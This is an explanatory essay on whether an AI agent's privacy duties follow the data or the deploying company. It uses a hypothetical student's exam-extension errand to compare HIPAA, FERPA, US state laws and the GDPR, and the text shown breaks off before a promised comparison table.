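# Should an AI agent's obligations travel with the data or with its deployer?

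## What would it mean for an agent's obligations to follow the data or the deployer?

An AI agent is an AI system that completes tasks for someone by taking actions in other software, such as reading messages, filling in forms and sending email. A personal agent works inside one person's own accounts. It may have access to their inbox, hospital portal, university account and private chats at once, and it can move information from one to another.

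Lawmakers wrote many privacy rules for a time when each organisation kept its own files. When the US Congress passed the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA) in 1996, most confidential health information was in paper records, according to *Health Information Privacy Beyond HIPAA* (2019), a report by NCVHS, the committee that advises the US government on health data. HIPAA binds health care providers, health plans and their contractors. The Family Educational Rights and Privacy Act (FERPA) binds schools and universities that take federal money. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), by contrast, covers almost anyone who handles personal data. The same fact can therefore lose or gain legal protection as an agent moves it from one service to another. Should the agent's duties depend on who runs it, or should they stay with the information wherever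 the agent takes it?

### What a personal agent does with information

Products of this kind are already on sale. OpenAI's September 2026 announcement, *Introducing dots*, describes "always-on agents built to handle everything". The Japanese version, *dots のご紹介* (2026), adds that each agent has its own cloud computer, can connect to more than 4,000 apps, and learns its user's preferences as it works.

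*Agentic Artificial Intelligence from the Perspective of Data Protection* (2026), from the Spanish data protection authority (AEPD), is a good official guide to the mechanics. A language model breaks the user's goal into smaller tasks and picks a tool for each. One tool accesses an account and returns text, which enters the agent's working context, the material the model processes when it produces its next step. If the model runs on another company's servers, the text goes there too. The software may then save some of it in long-term memory, which persists from one session to the next. OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT* lists "content from connected apps, such as Gmail" among the sources that memory can draw on. The system also keeps logs of its operation, which can hold the prompts and results of every task it has run. Finally, the model writes new text and a tool sends it somewhere.

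An agent can send data out without sending anything that looks like a message. As the AEPD points out, each call to an internet service is in effect a partial output of the system, and the user may never see it. For example, according to an OpenAI help page, where web search is available, information in the conversation may help formulate the search. An agent that looks up a drug's side effects may therefore reveal something about a patient to the search engine.

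Agents also summarise, combine and draw inferences from documents, often without passing on any document in full. An agent might write, "She cannot sit a three-hour exam while on her new medication." That sentence may not appear in any file the agent read, yet it reveals much of what a doctor's letter contained. Any rule meant to stay with information has to handle sentences like this.

### Dana's exam extension

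Dana, a student at an American university, has epilepsy. After a seizure, she asks her agent to arrange an exam extension and deal with a trip she can no longer take. The agent reads a neurologist's letter in the hospital portal, her record in the university portal, and a chat in which she told her friend Sam about the seizure and he mentioned his own depression. The agent then writes to the university's disability office, her lecturer and her travel insurer.

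| Flow | From | To | What moves | About whom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Hospital portal | Agent | Neurologist's letter with diagnosis and medication | Dana |
| 2 | University portal | Agent | Enrolment, exam dates, grades | Dana |
| 3 | Messaging account | Agent | The chat about the seizure, including Sam's depression | Dana and Sam |
| 4 | Agent | Model developer | Text from flows 1 to 3, as input to the model | Dana and Sam |
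| 5 | Agent | Memory store | Details saved for later tasks | Dana, perhaps Sam |
| 6 | Agent | Disability office | Request for an extension, with medical evidence | Dana |
| 7 | Agent | Lecturer | Request for a new exam date | Dana |
| 8 | Agent | Travel insurer | Claim for the cancelled trip | Dana |

Dana is the user, the person on whose behalf the agent acts. The deployer is the organisation that puts the agent into service and sets its rules, here a company that sells the agent to consumers and decides which accounts it can connect to. The model developer, which trained the underlying language model, is a separate firm in this example. If the deployer had developed the model itself, flow 4 would stay within one company. The hospital, the university and the messaging company are source services. The disability office, the lecturer and the insurer are recipients. The first two recipients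 are part of the university, but Dana might gladly send the disability office a letter that she would not want her lecturer to read.

The EU's AI Act gives "deployer" a different meaning from the one used here. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) explains that a deployer under the Act is a person or body that uses an AI system under its own authority, while the company that supplies the system is a provider. A university that bought an agent for its staff would therefore be a deployer under the Act, and the company behind Dana's agent would normally be a provider.

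A data subject is the person a piece of information is about. Dana and Sam are both data subjects, but Sam is also a third party, because he neither uses the agent nor agreed to it. He wrote to a friend and was never asked whether a software company could process what he wrote. His position is common, since mailboxes and chats are full of other people's messages. Privacy International raised this concern about OpenAI's earlier agent product in *Do early steps into agentic AI respect our needs for privacy*, asking, "What happens to your data, your family's data, or your employer's data?"

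Most people would easily decide what belongs in each outgoing message. The disability office probably needs the diagnosis. The lecturer needs a date and perhaps word that the office has approved the request. The insurer needs evidence that Dana was unfit to travel, not her grades. None of the three messages should mention Sam's depression. Gardhouse and colleagues describe a similar case, in which an agent booking a medical appointment may have to share the user's medical history but should withhold her finances. They describe mistakes about what to share as breaches of contextual integrity. Under the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's theory of that name, privacy depends on whether a transfer fits the norms of its social setting. *Beyond Disclosure* (2026) applies the theory to persistent memory, the destination of flow 5, from which a health detail can resurface months later in a task unrelated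 to health.

Agreement about what the agent should send leaves open who has a duty to make it so, and under which rule.

### Rules tied to the holder and rules tied to the information

An actor-bound rule applies because of who holds the information, while a data-bound rule applies because of what the information is, whoever holds it. Both labels are simplifications. Actor-bound rules usually depend on content too. HIPAA, for example, covers a hospital's patient records but not its catering accounts. And laws can only be enforced against people and organizations, so a data-bound rule is a duty that each new holder acquires by receiving the information.

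The two kinds of obligation give different results when information changes hands, as in flow 1. HHS, the US health department, which enforces HIPAA, has published guidance on patients who direct a hospital to send their records to an app. If the app's maker is neither an organisation that HIPAA covers nor a contractor working for one, the records are "no longer subject to the protections of the HIPAA Rules" once they arrive, and the hospital is not liable for what happens to them next. If the hospital supplied the app, it could be liable when the app discloses the records improperly. The business relationship behind the app differs between the two cases, even though Dana's letter and the software that reads it could be identical.

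If obligations follow the deployer, the duties surrounding the letter depend on who runs the agent. A hospital's agent would carry the hospital's duties, while a consumer company's agent would carry whatever duties consumer companies have. If obligations followed the data, the identity of the company would matter much less. The duties would depend on what the letter contains, and they would be the same at flow 1, at flow 4 and at flow 8, when the insurer opens its mail.

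The best argument for actor-bound rules is that they make somebody accountable. Under HIPAA, as NCVHS describe it, carefully defined custodians have clear responsibilities and face penalties when they fail. A hospital knows its duties before any record arrives, so it can train staff, write contracts and buy suitable software. A patient has an institution to complain about. This matters more with agents, because a single request may pass through half a dozen companies in a minute, and each of them could plausibly blame another. The deployer can also change how the agent works. ICO's *Tech futures*, a January 2026 report on agentic AI from the UK's data protection regulator, found that design choices, such as which data and tools a system can reach, affect how data protection law applies and how people can exercise their rights. The deployer makes many of those choices, while Dana makes a few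 and Sam makes none.

The opposing argument starts from the harm. If an insurer learns that Sam has depression, it makes little difference to Sam whether a clinic or a chat assistant disclosed it. Protection that ends at the boundary of a regulated organisation ignores this, and an agent routinely crosses such boundaries. NCVHS praises HIPAA's clarity but concedes that the American patchwork of privacy laws breaks down when a custodian discloses health information outside HIPAA's coverage, or when the information originates outside it. In 2007 the committee had already called for better protection for all uses of health data by all users, whether or not HIPAA covered them.

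European institutions state the same ideal. The European Commission's *Rules on international data transfers* describes safeguards to ensure "that the protection travels with the data", and *International transfers and international cooperation*, from the EDPB, the board of EU data protection authorities, says that protection "should travel with the data". Both concern personal data that leaves Europe, not a student's agent emailing an insurer, but the phrase still describes the purpose of a data-bound rule.

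A duty that follows the data, though, is only useful if the holder knows what data it has. Dana's lecturer may receive one software-written line about a medical problem, with nothing to show that it came from a neurologist's letter. It seems hard to expect much more than ordinary discretion from the lecturer. And if everyone who handles a fact owes a duty, a regulator may have too many parties to watch any of them closely.

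### Three senses of "the agent's obligations"

An agent is not a legal person, so nobody can sue it, fine it or hold it to a contract. Its "obligations" may therefore mean legal duties on people and organisations, behaviour that a developer has trained into the agent, or limits that external software imposes on it. The title question has a different answer for each meaning, and much confusion comes from mixing them up.

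The AEPD treats agents as "means", tools with which an organisation processes personal data, and suggests analysing an agent that books business travel the same way as an office assistant or an outside travel agency doing the same job. The ICO likewise holds organisations responsible for the agents they develop, deploy or integrate. According to *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026), the Dutch regulator took a similar position in February 2026, warning that the deploying organisation remains fully accountable for highly autonomous agents with broad access to its systems. So where the table above lists "Agent", the legal obligations fall on the company that runs it, on Dana, or on both.

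It can be hard to settle which of them it is. Regulators have mostly written for organisations that use agents in their own business, and the AEPD guidance expressly leaves aside domestic use, where Dana's request begins. *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (Jenkins, Kitkowska and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop of thirty experts in Valencia and describes a wider difficulty. Legal duties attach to particular roles, sectors and settings, and these "do not map cleanly onto an end-to-end agentic AI workflow". In this first sense, legislators choose whether obligations follow the data or the deployer, and they can combine the two kinds of rule.

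A developer can train a model to keep medical details out of a message to a lecturer, whether or not any statute requires it. Researchers can also test an agent against a statute that does not bind it. *AgentCIScope* (2026) did something similar, sorting agents' leaks by the legal provision that protects the information. The agents did worst on FERPA, often failing to protect education records such as performance history, and leaked less where HIPAA's rules on health data applied. On that evidence, Dana's agent is more likely to protect her neurologist's letter than her grades. Such trained habits carry over into every product built on the model, though a deployer's instructions and a user's request can change how the agent behaves. The habits follow the data only to the extent that the model recognises what it is handling.

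Software limits do not depend on the model's judgement. Whoever configures the agent and its accounts sets some of these limits, which restrict what the agent can reach. OpenAI's *Workspace agents security overview* explains that an agent's reach depends in practice on permissions in the source system, the access granted to each app, and settings chosen by the organisation's administrator. Other limits track the information itself. *An AI Agent Execution Environment to Safeguard User Data* (2026) presents GAAP, a system that traces private data as the agent works and intercepts each request to an outside service. GAAP blocks any disclosure the user has not permitted. If permission is unclear, it pauses the agent and asks the user.

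With GAAP in place, Dana might see a question before flow 8 about whether the neurologist's letter should go to the insurer. The restriction follows the data from step to step, but only within the system. GAAP treats the user's own prompt as public, so it would not protect a diagnosis that Dana typed into her request. It also cannot control the letter once the insurer has received it. What happens to the letter then depends on the insurer and whatever duties the law gives insurers.

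## Whom do HIPAA and FERPA bind, and where does their protection stop?

A software company has duties under HIPAA or FERPA only if it works for an organisation that the law regulates, however many diagnoses or exam marks it holds.

### Who and what HIPAA covers

HIPAA's main definitions are in the Code of Federal Regulations, at *45 CFR § 160.103* (2020). A covered entity is a health plan, a health care clearinghouse (a company that converts billing data from one format to another), or a health care provider that sends health information electronically as part of certain standard transactions, mostly billing and insurance paperwork. HIPAA therefore covers nearly every hospital, but it may not cover a clinic that takes only cash or an app that gives health advice and never bills an insurer.

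Protected health information is, roughly, identifiable information that a provider, health plan, employer or clearinghouse creates or receives and that relates to someone's health, care or payment for care. It can be spoken or recorded in any medium, and divulging it in any manner counts as "disclosure". If a hospital's agent wrote to the university that Dana "cannot sit a three-hour exam while on her new medication", HIPAA would cover that sentence just as it covers the neurologist's letter.

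A business associate is a person or company that handles protected health information on behalf of a covered entity, such as a hospital, for example to process claims or analyse data. It need not be in the health business. HHS's *Covered Entities and Business Associates* explains that the hospital must have a written contract that specifies the contractor's job and requires it to protect the information as HIPAA demands. Business associates are also directly liable to the government for violating some of HIPAA's rules, even if the hospital drafted a poor contract. A subcontractor that handles the information for a business associate is a business associate too, so the duties can pass down a long chain of companies, as long as each one is ultimately working for the hospital.

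### Fetching the neurologist's letter in two ways

Suppose the hospital offers patients an agent it bought from a software company, and Dana uses it to fetch her neurologist's letter. The software company receives the letter on the hospital's behalf, so it is a business associate. If it sends the text to a separate model developer, the developer is a subcontractor with its own duties, and the software company must first have a suitable contract with it. HIPAA still covers details stored in the agent's memory while either company keeps them for the hospital. Its protection ends only when the agent, with Dana's authorisation, sends the letter to the disability office, which does not work for the hospital.

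Now suppose that Dana chose the agent herself. HIPAA gives patients the right to access their records, including the right to have a hospital send electronic records to an app. OpenAI's *Health in ChatGPT*, for example, instructs users to search for their provider, sign in to the provider's system and consent. The hospital's records system then releases the letter, and HIPAA stops applying to that copy when the agent's company receives it.

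| Step | Agent supplied by the hospital | Agent chosen by Dana |
|---|---|---|
| Hospital releases the letter | HIPAA binds the hospital | HIPAA binds the hospital |
| Agent's company receives it | HIPAA binds the company as a business associate | **HIPAA stops applying to this copy** |
| Model developer processes it | HIPAA binds the developer as a subcontractor | No HIPAA duty |
| Agent's memory stores details | HIPAA still applies | No HIPAA duty |
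| Disability office receives the letter | **HIPAA stops applying to this copy** | No HIPAA duty |

HIPAA continues to protect the hospital's own copy, but the hospital has little power to protect the copy it sends out. According to HHS, a hospital generally cannot refuse to send records to an app the patient has chosen, even if the app will share them for research or store them without encryption. The hospital may warn Dana about the risks. It does not need a business associate contract with the app's maker, because helping a patient get her own records does not make a company the hospital's contractor. Accepting the terms of use for connecting to the hospital's system does not make it one either.

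HHS wrote that guidance about apps, but the result would almost certainly be the same if an agent instead opened the portal in a browser with Dana's password. HIPAA does not restrict what patients do with their records, and the agent's company still would not be working for the hospital.

A rule that binds particular actors can add protection to a fact as well as remove it. Sam told a friend about his depression in a chat, so HIPAA never applied to the message, and it would not apply when Dana's own agent read it. If the hospital's agent had read the same chat, a health care provider would have received identifiable information about Sam's mental health. Under the wording of HIPAA's definition, the message could then have become protected health information, even if Sam was not a patient anywhere.

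HHS cannot easily close the gap by regulation. When it wrote the Privacy Rule, the department said that "our jurisdiction under the statute is limited to" health plans, clearinghouses and providers that use the standard transactions (reproduced in Bricker Graydon's *HIPAA Regulations*). Congress later made business associates directly liable, but it has not done the same for companies that work only for the patient. The current rules in the eCFR, the government's online edition of its regulations, still cover the original three groups and their business associates.

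The newest federal rule will probably increase the amount of health data that leaves HIPAA's protection. In November 2026, HHS published a rewrite of the Privacy Rule that cuts the deadline for answering a patient's records request from 30 days to 15 (Gayed, *HHS Just Halved the Wait for Your Medical Records*, 2026). The rule takes effect on January 19, 2027, and organisations must comply by July 19. Transfers to personal health apps will be free (Pennic, *HHS Issues Final HIPAA Privacy Rule*, 2026). Patients should find it easier to get their records, and they will also find it easier to move them to companies that have no obligations to them under HIPAA.

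### What consumer health products promise

OpenAI opened ChatGPT Health to users across the US in July 2026 and announced its extension to OpenAI's personal agents on November 19, according to *If AI Reads Your Medical Record, It Should Show Its Work* (Austria, 2026). In *The health AI agent rush*, Christakis compared it with four rivals that Anthropic, Amazon, Microsoft and Perplexity launched in early 2026, and concluded that none of the five consumer products operates as a HIPAA covered entity. Amazon's is the least clear case because it began as a service for members of One Medical, Amazon's own chain of clinics, and clinics are usually covered entities.

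OpenAI's *Health Privacy Notice* (2026) refers to the consumer health data laws of Washington and Nevada but does not mention HIPAA. OpenAI promises not to sell the data, and not to use records synced from a hospital to train its foundation models or target advertisements. But depending on the user's settings, it may use conversations that refer to those records, and "content derived from" them, to improve its models. OpenAI's promises would therefore cover Dana's letter more fully than her agent's summary of it.

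HIPAA can apply to OpenAI's business products. Epstein Becker Green's *Health Care Without the Hospital*, a law firm's analysis, notes that ChatGPT for Healthcare, which OpenAI sells to health care organisations, includes HIPAA-compliant options. For some of its other business services, OpenAI's *HIPAA Guide* forbids customers to create accounts for patients directly on OpenAI's services. A hospital that wanted to build an agent for patients on those services would have to offer it through its own product. OpenAI could therefore have HIPAA duties when it processes a letter for a hospital but not when it processes the same letter for Dana.

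On the consumer side, Sara Geoghegan, a lawyer at the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), said in EPIC's *ChatGPT Health feature draws concern from privacy critics over sensitive medical data* (2026) that ChatGPT is "only bound by its own disclosures and promises". This fairly describes the absence of HIPAA protection, but it goes too far as a description of American law. Federal regulators can punish a company that breaks its privacy promises, and some states impose duties that no privacy policy can remove.

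### FERPA and the agent in the university portal

FERPA's coverage is similarly limited, applying to institutions that receive federal education funding. An education record is one that directly relates to a student and that the institution, or someone acting for it, maintains. The word "maintains" narrows this definition considerably. In *Owasso v. Falvo* (2002), the Supreme Court held that work students grade for one another is not an education record, at least until the teacher collects it and records the grades.

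A university normally needs a student's consent before it discloses her education records. One large exception covers "school officials" who the university has determined have a legitimate educational interest in the records. Under Department of Education regulations, an outside company can count as a school official if it does work the university would otherwise give to employees, the university directly controls how the company uses and maintains the records, and the company follows FERPA's limits on redisclosure.

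The university might buy a tutor agent from a company. The agent reads Dana's grades, detects that she struggles with statistics, and keeps notes on her progress. If the arrangement passes the direct control test, the university can give the company Dana's grades without asking her. The notes are probably education records too, because the company maintains them on the university's behalf.

Direct control usually comes from a contract. The contract can determine whether the company keeps transcripts, trains on them, or sends them to another developer, though it can't dictate every sentence a model will write. A university has a weak claim to direct control if it accepts standard terms that the vendor can change at any time. Agents make direct control harder to establish because each new tool or connected service is another place the records might go.

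If Dana instead buys her own tutor agent and logs it in to the same portal, it reads the same grades and writes the same notes about statistics. FERPA gives Dana a right to inspect her records and does not restrict what she does with them. The agent's company works for her, not for the university, so neither its copy of her grades nor its notes are education records. The university's own records remain protected, as the hospital's did.

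Unlike the hospital, the university could probably block outside agents from its portal, because FERPA gives students a right to inspect their records but no general right to have them sent to an app. Blocking them would keep the grades under FERPA's protection, but it might also stop a disabled student from using software she relies on.

FERPA's enforcement is also weaker than HIPAA's. The Department of Education's main sanction is to withhold federal money from the institution, which is so severe that it is hard to use for an ordinary leak. The Supreme Court held in *Gonzaga University v. Doe* (2002) that students cannot sue under the statute. The company behind the tutor agent answers mainly to the university under its contract, whereas a hospital's contractor also answers to HHS.

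The neurologist's letter regains federal protection when it reaches the disability office, this time under FERPA. It becomes an education record because it relates directly to Dana and the university now maintains it. HIPAA's definition of protected health information in the Code of Federal Regulations excludes such records, which avoids applying two sets of rules to one file. The office could tell the lecturer about the new exam date under FERPA's school official exception. It could share the diagnosis under that exception only if the lecturer had a legitimate educational interest in knowing it.

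### Regulatory dodges

Companies can also exploit these boundaries. *The Great Regulatory Dodge* (Nissenbaum, Strandburg and Viljoen, 2023) calls it a "regulatory dodge" when a company uses legal openings, together with technology and corporate structure, to get around the letter or spirit of a sector's privacy law. In a scoping dodge, a company does much the same thing as the organisations a law regulates but falls outside the law's definitions.

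Fertility apps are the main example of where HIPAA's protection stops. These apps record menstrual cycles, sex drive, pregnancy tests and moods, and some market themselves as a source of expert insight into a user's body. The companies arguably meet HIPAA's definition of a health care provider, but the law generally doesn't cover them because they don't send health information as part of standard billing transactions. If an app partners with an insurer, HIPAA may cover that part of its business but not the version offered directly to consumers. Users of that version have to rely largely on the company's privacy policy. Flo, one of the most popular fertility apps, settled with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) in 2021 over allegations that it had shared health information with companies including Facebook and Google after promising to keep it private.

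Nissenbaum and colleagues think that such apps belong under health privacy rules because the apps collect the same sort of information as a doctor, offer expertise that people use to make health decisions, and have far more information than their users do. This seems right for fertility apps but is harder to apply to Dana's agent, which reads a medical letter, negotiates with a university and makes an insurance claim within a few minutes. The agent handles health information without offering medical expertise, so treating its maker as a clinic would be strange. But treating the maker as an ordinary shop would ignore the medical information in the letter.

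Education privacy law also has gaps in scope. Nissenbaum and colleagues observe that online learning companies easily avoid FERPA because they do not themselves receive Department of Education funding. Dana's tutor agent falls outside FERPA for the same reason.

One way to keep businesses from avoiding a privacy law is to define its scope by activity, as the Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act of 1999 (GLBA) does for financial privacy. The Act defines a "financial institution" as a business that engages in financial activities, whatever the business calls itself, so it clearly covers payment apps such as Venmo and Google Pay.

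The Act has another weakness, which Nissenbaum and colleagues call an exception dodge. A company must give customers notice and a chance to opt out before it discloses their private financial information to most outside companies, but not before it discloses the information to an affiliate, meaning a company under the same ownership. That made some sense when the typical affiliates were a bank and its brokerage, but Google Pay's affiliates include advertising and analytics businesses. If those businesses had separate owners, the same transfer would require notice and an opt-out, so the exception rewards a company for buying the firms it wants to share data with.

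An activity-based law for agents would have the same problem if it copied this exception. If Congress extended health privacy duties to any company that handles medical records for consumers, the law would cover a large technology company that did so. But the exception would still let the company pass what its agent learned to a shopping or advertising business it owned.

The exception also affects Dana's letter. A travel insurer that only refunds cancelled trips does not pay for medical care, so HIPAA would not treat it as a health plan. It is a financial institution under the GLBA. That Act would let it share the letter with an affiliate without telling Dana, although state insurance law may well be stricter.

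### Federal and state repairs

The FTC's Health Breach Notification Rule is the main federal rule for health apps that HIPAA doesn't cover. It requires makers of personal health records to tell users and the FTC when someone acquires users' information without authorisation. The FTC issued the rule in 2009 and barely used it for more than a decade. Then it began to argue that a "breach" includes a company's own decision to share data without the user's permission. Two commissioners objected to this reading, and one called it a "Rube Goldberg interpretation". The FTC later applied it in cases against the prescription service GoodRx and the maker of a fertility app.

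The FTC has since written its interpretation into the rule. The amended version took effect on July 29, 2024 (Moen 2026, *ai therapy apps and your privacy*). It covers electronic health records that can draw information from several sources and are mainly for the individual's use. An agent connected to Dana's hospital and her fitness tracker could fit that description. But the rule mostly requires notification after a breach, and if Dana clicked "agree" on a broad permission, there may not have been one. Nissenbaum and colleagues call the remedy "weak tea" compared with HIPAA's protections.

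The FTC can also act against unfair and deceptive practices generally, and its orders sometimes require more than notification, but each order binds one company and comes after the harm. Its order against the therapy service BetterHelp, for example, required the company to pay $7.8 million to consumers and banned it from sharing health data for advertising, with or without consent.

California took a more direct route. Its Confidentiality of Medical Information Act treats a business as a health care provider if it offers consumers software designed to maintain medical information, whether to help them manage it or for diagnosis and treatment. The rule is still actor-bound, but it defines the actor by what its product does. The state's attorney general relied heavily on the Act in a case against the fertility app Glow. A dedicated health feature that stores hospital records seems likely to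 qualify. A general agent's status is less clear because, even if its memory holds a lot of medical information, it was not designed specifically to maintain it.

Washington's My Health My Data Act comes closest to making obligations travel with the data. It covers information that someone can reasonably link to a consumer and that identifies their past, present or future health, including health facts that a company infers from other data. HCCA, the professional association for health care compliance staff, calls this law and Nevada's similar one arguably the strictest privacy laws in the country. The Washington Act exempts records that HIPAA and FERPA already protect, but it doesn't exempt hospitals as a whole, so it starts to apply roughly where HIPAA's protection ends.

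If Dana lived in Washington, her agent's company would need her consent to collect the letter, unless collection was necessary for a service she had requested. She could also sue over violations. If Sam lived there, the Act, read literally, would require the company to get his consent before collecting his message about depression. The exception for necessary collection applies only to a service requested by the person the data is about, and Sam requested nothing. It is hard to see how an agent could read anyone's inbox under that literal reading, so courts may look for a narrower one.

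By December 1, 2025, only nineteen states had comprehensive consumer privacy laws. According to HCCA, seven of these laws, including those in California, Colorado and Maryland, exempt only protected health information under HIPAA. The other twelve, including those in Texas, Virginia and Connecticut, also exempt covered entities and business associates as organisations. For example, if a hospital records visitors' number plates in its car park, HIPAA generally does not cover the data, and in those twelve states the consumer privacy law does not either.

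For agents, the exemption for business associates is more worrying. HCCA gives the example of a technology company with 10,000 customers, only one of which is a HIPAA covered entity. The company has HIPAA duties only for that customer's data, but because it is a business associate, the plain text of the twelve laws exempts the whole company, including everything it holds for the other 9,999. On this reading, a company that sold agents to the public could become exempt from Virginia's privacy law by signing a contract with one clinic. HCCA warns that a court or regulator might reject that result.

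Courts have sometimes let universities use an exemption for financial institutions in Illinois's biometric privacy law. The exemption covers institutions subject to the Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act, which include universities because they administer federal student loans. Nissenbaum and colleagues cite cases in which universities benefited from it when students challenged remote exam proctoring. DePaul University defeated one such lawsuit in 2022. The exemption covered proctoring, which has nothing to do with lending, because it applies to the whole institution.

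Many of the state laws apply only to companies that process data about at least 100,000 of the state's residents, so a start-up whose agent has a few thousand users in each state may owe nothing under them. None of the health rules would cover Dana's grades. Once her agent has copied them out of the portal, their protection depends on general consumer law and the company's promises.

Congress could replace much of this patchwork. In November 2025, Senator Bill Cassidy introduced the Health Information Privacy Reform Act, which would extend protections like HIPAA's to health data from apps and wearable devices. Such a law would keep companies from avoiding health privacy obligations by staying outside HIPAA's scope. It would still need narrow exceptions, and it would not change FERPA.

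### What rules for professional roles do well

HIPAA's narrow scope allows its rules to suit medicine. A hospital can share Dana's records for treatment, payment and ordinary operations without asking her each time. Her neurologist can send a scan to an epilepsy clinic while she is still unconscious. Psychotherapy notes get extra protection, and staff can use their professional judgement about what to tell a relative who is caring for a patient. Nissenbaum and colleagues argue that requiring explicit consent for each of these transfers would be inappropriate in medicine. An agent that asked permission before each routine referral would delay care, and patients would soon approve every request without reading it.

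HIPAA is also strict where medical care requires it. With narrow exceptions, a hospital cannot sell Dana's records or use them for advertising unless she signs a detailed authorisation, and it cannot refuse to treat her if she declines. Under California's general consumer privacy law, by contrast, a business can generally sell personal information until the consumer tells it to stop.

It would be hard to reproduce these distinctions in a broad rule about "health data", because they depend on who is sending the information and why. A neurologist should be able to share a diagnosis freely with an emergency doctor but hardly ever with an advertiser. HIPAA can treat these cases differently because it was written for people with known jobs, licences and professional duties. Dana's agent has none of these, and the company behind it may act as her secretary in one message and her insurance broker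 in the next.

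## Does the GDPR bind the data itself?

The GDPR covers hospitals, universities, insurers and companies that sell AI agents, because they all handle personal data. If Dana lived in Ireland, her diagnosis would keep its legal protection when her agent copied it out of the hospital portal. For this reason, people often describe the GDPR as a law that follows the data.

This is right about what triggers the law but misleading about the duties, which fall on the people and organisations that handle the data. Many of those duties start again with each new holder. An insurer that receives Dana's letter must obey the GDPR just as the hospital did, but it can use the letter for its own purposes and keep it for as long as those purposes require.

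### Who owes the duties

Article 4 of the GDPR defines personal data as any information relating to an identified or identifiable person. Processing means doing almost anything with that information. *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Innovation* (2026), a report from Ireland's Data Protection Commission, lists retrieving and consulting data as processing, along with collecting and disclosing it. Dana's agent therefore processes the neurologist's letter just by reading it.

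Courts interpret the definition of personal data broadly. In *Nowak* (2017), a trainee accountant in Ireland wanted to see his script from an exam he had failed. The Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, held that his answers and the examiner's comments were both his personal data. Unlike FERPA's definition of an education record, the GDPR's definition does not depend on who maintains the information. The agent's sentence about Dana's exam and her new medication is personal data from the moment the model writes it, even if no earlier file contained it.

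Article 9 sets stricter rules for "special categories" of data, which include health, ethnic origin, religious belief, political opinion and sexual orientation. Nobody may process this data unless an exception applies, such as the person's explicit consent or the provision of medical care. In 2024, the Court of Justice held that an online order for pharmacy-only medicine counts as health data even if the medicine needs no prescription. Dana's epilepsy and Sam's depression are health data. Dana's grades are ordinary personal data, but the GDPR still protects them more than US law does once they leave the university.

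Most duties fall on the controller, the party that decides why and how to use personal data. A controller needs a legal basis for each use. Article 6 lists six: consent, a contract with the person, a legal obligation, someone's vital interests, a public task, and a "legitimate interest" that the person's rights do not outweigh. The controller must also collect no more than it needs, keep the data secure and delete it once the purpose ends. A processor handles data on a controller's behalf and has fewer duties. For example, an Irish hospital is the controller of its patient files, and a cloud company that stores them is its processor.

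The GDPR's controller and processor resemble HIPAA's covered entity and business associate, except that a company in any line of business can be a controller. The company can also be outside Europe. Article 3 covers, for example, a Californian company that offers its agent to people in Ireland. Lawyers can argue about who the controller is when an agent acts for a private individual, but suppose that the company behind Dana's agent is one.

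### What a new holder takes on

Under Article 5, a controller must collect data for a specific purpose and must not later use it in a way incompatible with that purpose. To judge compatibility under Article 6(4), the controller considers the link between the old and new purposes, the context in which it collected the data, the data's sensitivity, the possible effects of the new use on the person, and any safeguards, such as encryption. It can skip this test if the person consents to the new use or a law authorises it.

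Suppose the agent's company collected Dana's letter to arrange an exam extension and now wants to use it to recommend health products. The two purposes have little in common, Dana shared the letter for an errand, and it is about her health. The company would almost certainly fail the test and need her consent.

The original purpose does not automatically bind the next controller. A controller that discloses data must check that the disclosure fits its own purpose, and the recipient needs a purpose and legal basis of its own. The travel insurer's purpose is to decide Dana's claim, not to treat her epilepsy. If the insurer later wants to use the letter to price her next policy, it must apply the compatibility test against the purpose of deciding the claim.

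*When 'agentic AI' meets data protection law* (Fenwick, Jurcys and Minssen, 2026) argues that purpose limitation becomes "functionally obsolete" when nobody can determine an autonomous agent's intent in advance. That claim seems too strong for Dana's request, whose purpose is as clear as it would be if she had asked a secretary. It is more convincing for an always-on agent that saves details in case they become useful, because "handling everything" is hardly a specific purpose.

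Article 14 applies when a controller gets someone's data from another source. The controller chooses its own purpose for the data, but it must tell the person what that purpose is, who the controller is, what data it holds and where the data came from. It must normally give this notice within a month, and no later than the first disclosure if it plans to pass the data on.

Dana already knows what her agent sent to the insurer, so she may need little further notice. Sam knows nothing about it, and the agent's company obtained his message from Dana's account, so Article 14 on its face requires the company to tell him. The company would probably rely on the exception for cases where notice is impossible or would take disproportionate effort. It would still have to protect Sam's interests in other ways, such as by publishing the information, but in practice that might mean a web page he never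 visits. Getting a separate notice from the maker of every friend's agent could be worse for him, though.

If Dana asks the company to delete what the agent's memory holds about her seizure, and the law entitles her to this, Article 19 requires the company to tell each recipient of the data about the deletion, unless this is impossible or takes disproportionate effort. The company must also tell Dana who the recipients are if she asks. To comply, it needs a record of every disclosure, including any search query that revealed her condition.

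The recipients don't have to delete their copies just because the company deleted its own. Each decides whether it still has grounds to keep the data. The insurer, for example, may need the letter in case Dana disputes its decision. In *Proximus* (2022), a case about a Belgian telephone directory, the Court of Justice set a stricter rule for controllers that rely on the same consent to hold a person's data. The person can withdraw that consent by contacting any one of them, and that controller must inform the others. This is close to a duty that follows the data, but it applies only when the controllers rely on the same consent.

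A processor has much less freedom than a new controller. If the model developer handles Dana's text only for the agent's company, Article 28 requires a contract obliging the developer to follow the company's documented instructions, keep the text confidential, and delete or return it when the work ends. The developer needs the company's authorisation to hire a subcontractor, must impose the same data protection obligations on the subcontractor, and remains liable to the company if the subcontractor fails to meet them.

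The developer can still choose technical details, such as which servers to use. But if it decides to train its next model on Dana's letter for its own benefit, it becomes a controller for that use and needs its own legal basis and an Article 9 exception.

Article 44 of the GDPR allows exports of personal data from the EU only on certain conditions, which also apply when the first foreign recipient passes the data to another. One basis for export is a European Commission decision that the destination protects data adequately. Without such a decision, the exporter often uses a standard contract written by the Commission. Under that contract, a foreign controller may generally use the data only for the purpose of the transfer. It may pass the data to someone else outside the EU only on limited grounds, for example if the new recipient accepts the same terms. Data subjects can enforce many of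 these terms.

A controller in Brazil that signs this contract may therefore have less freedom to choose a new purpose than one in Dublin, because it must generally get the person's consent, while the Dublin controller must apply the compatibility test. But if Dana gives her data directly to an American company, this is not a transfer under Article 44, according to EDPB guidance. The GDPR can still bind the company directly if it offers its agent to people in Europe.

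### Dana's flows in Ireland

Suppose Dana studies in Dublin and uses an Irish hospital and insurer. The table compares her position with the American case in which she chose the agent herself.

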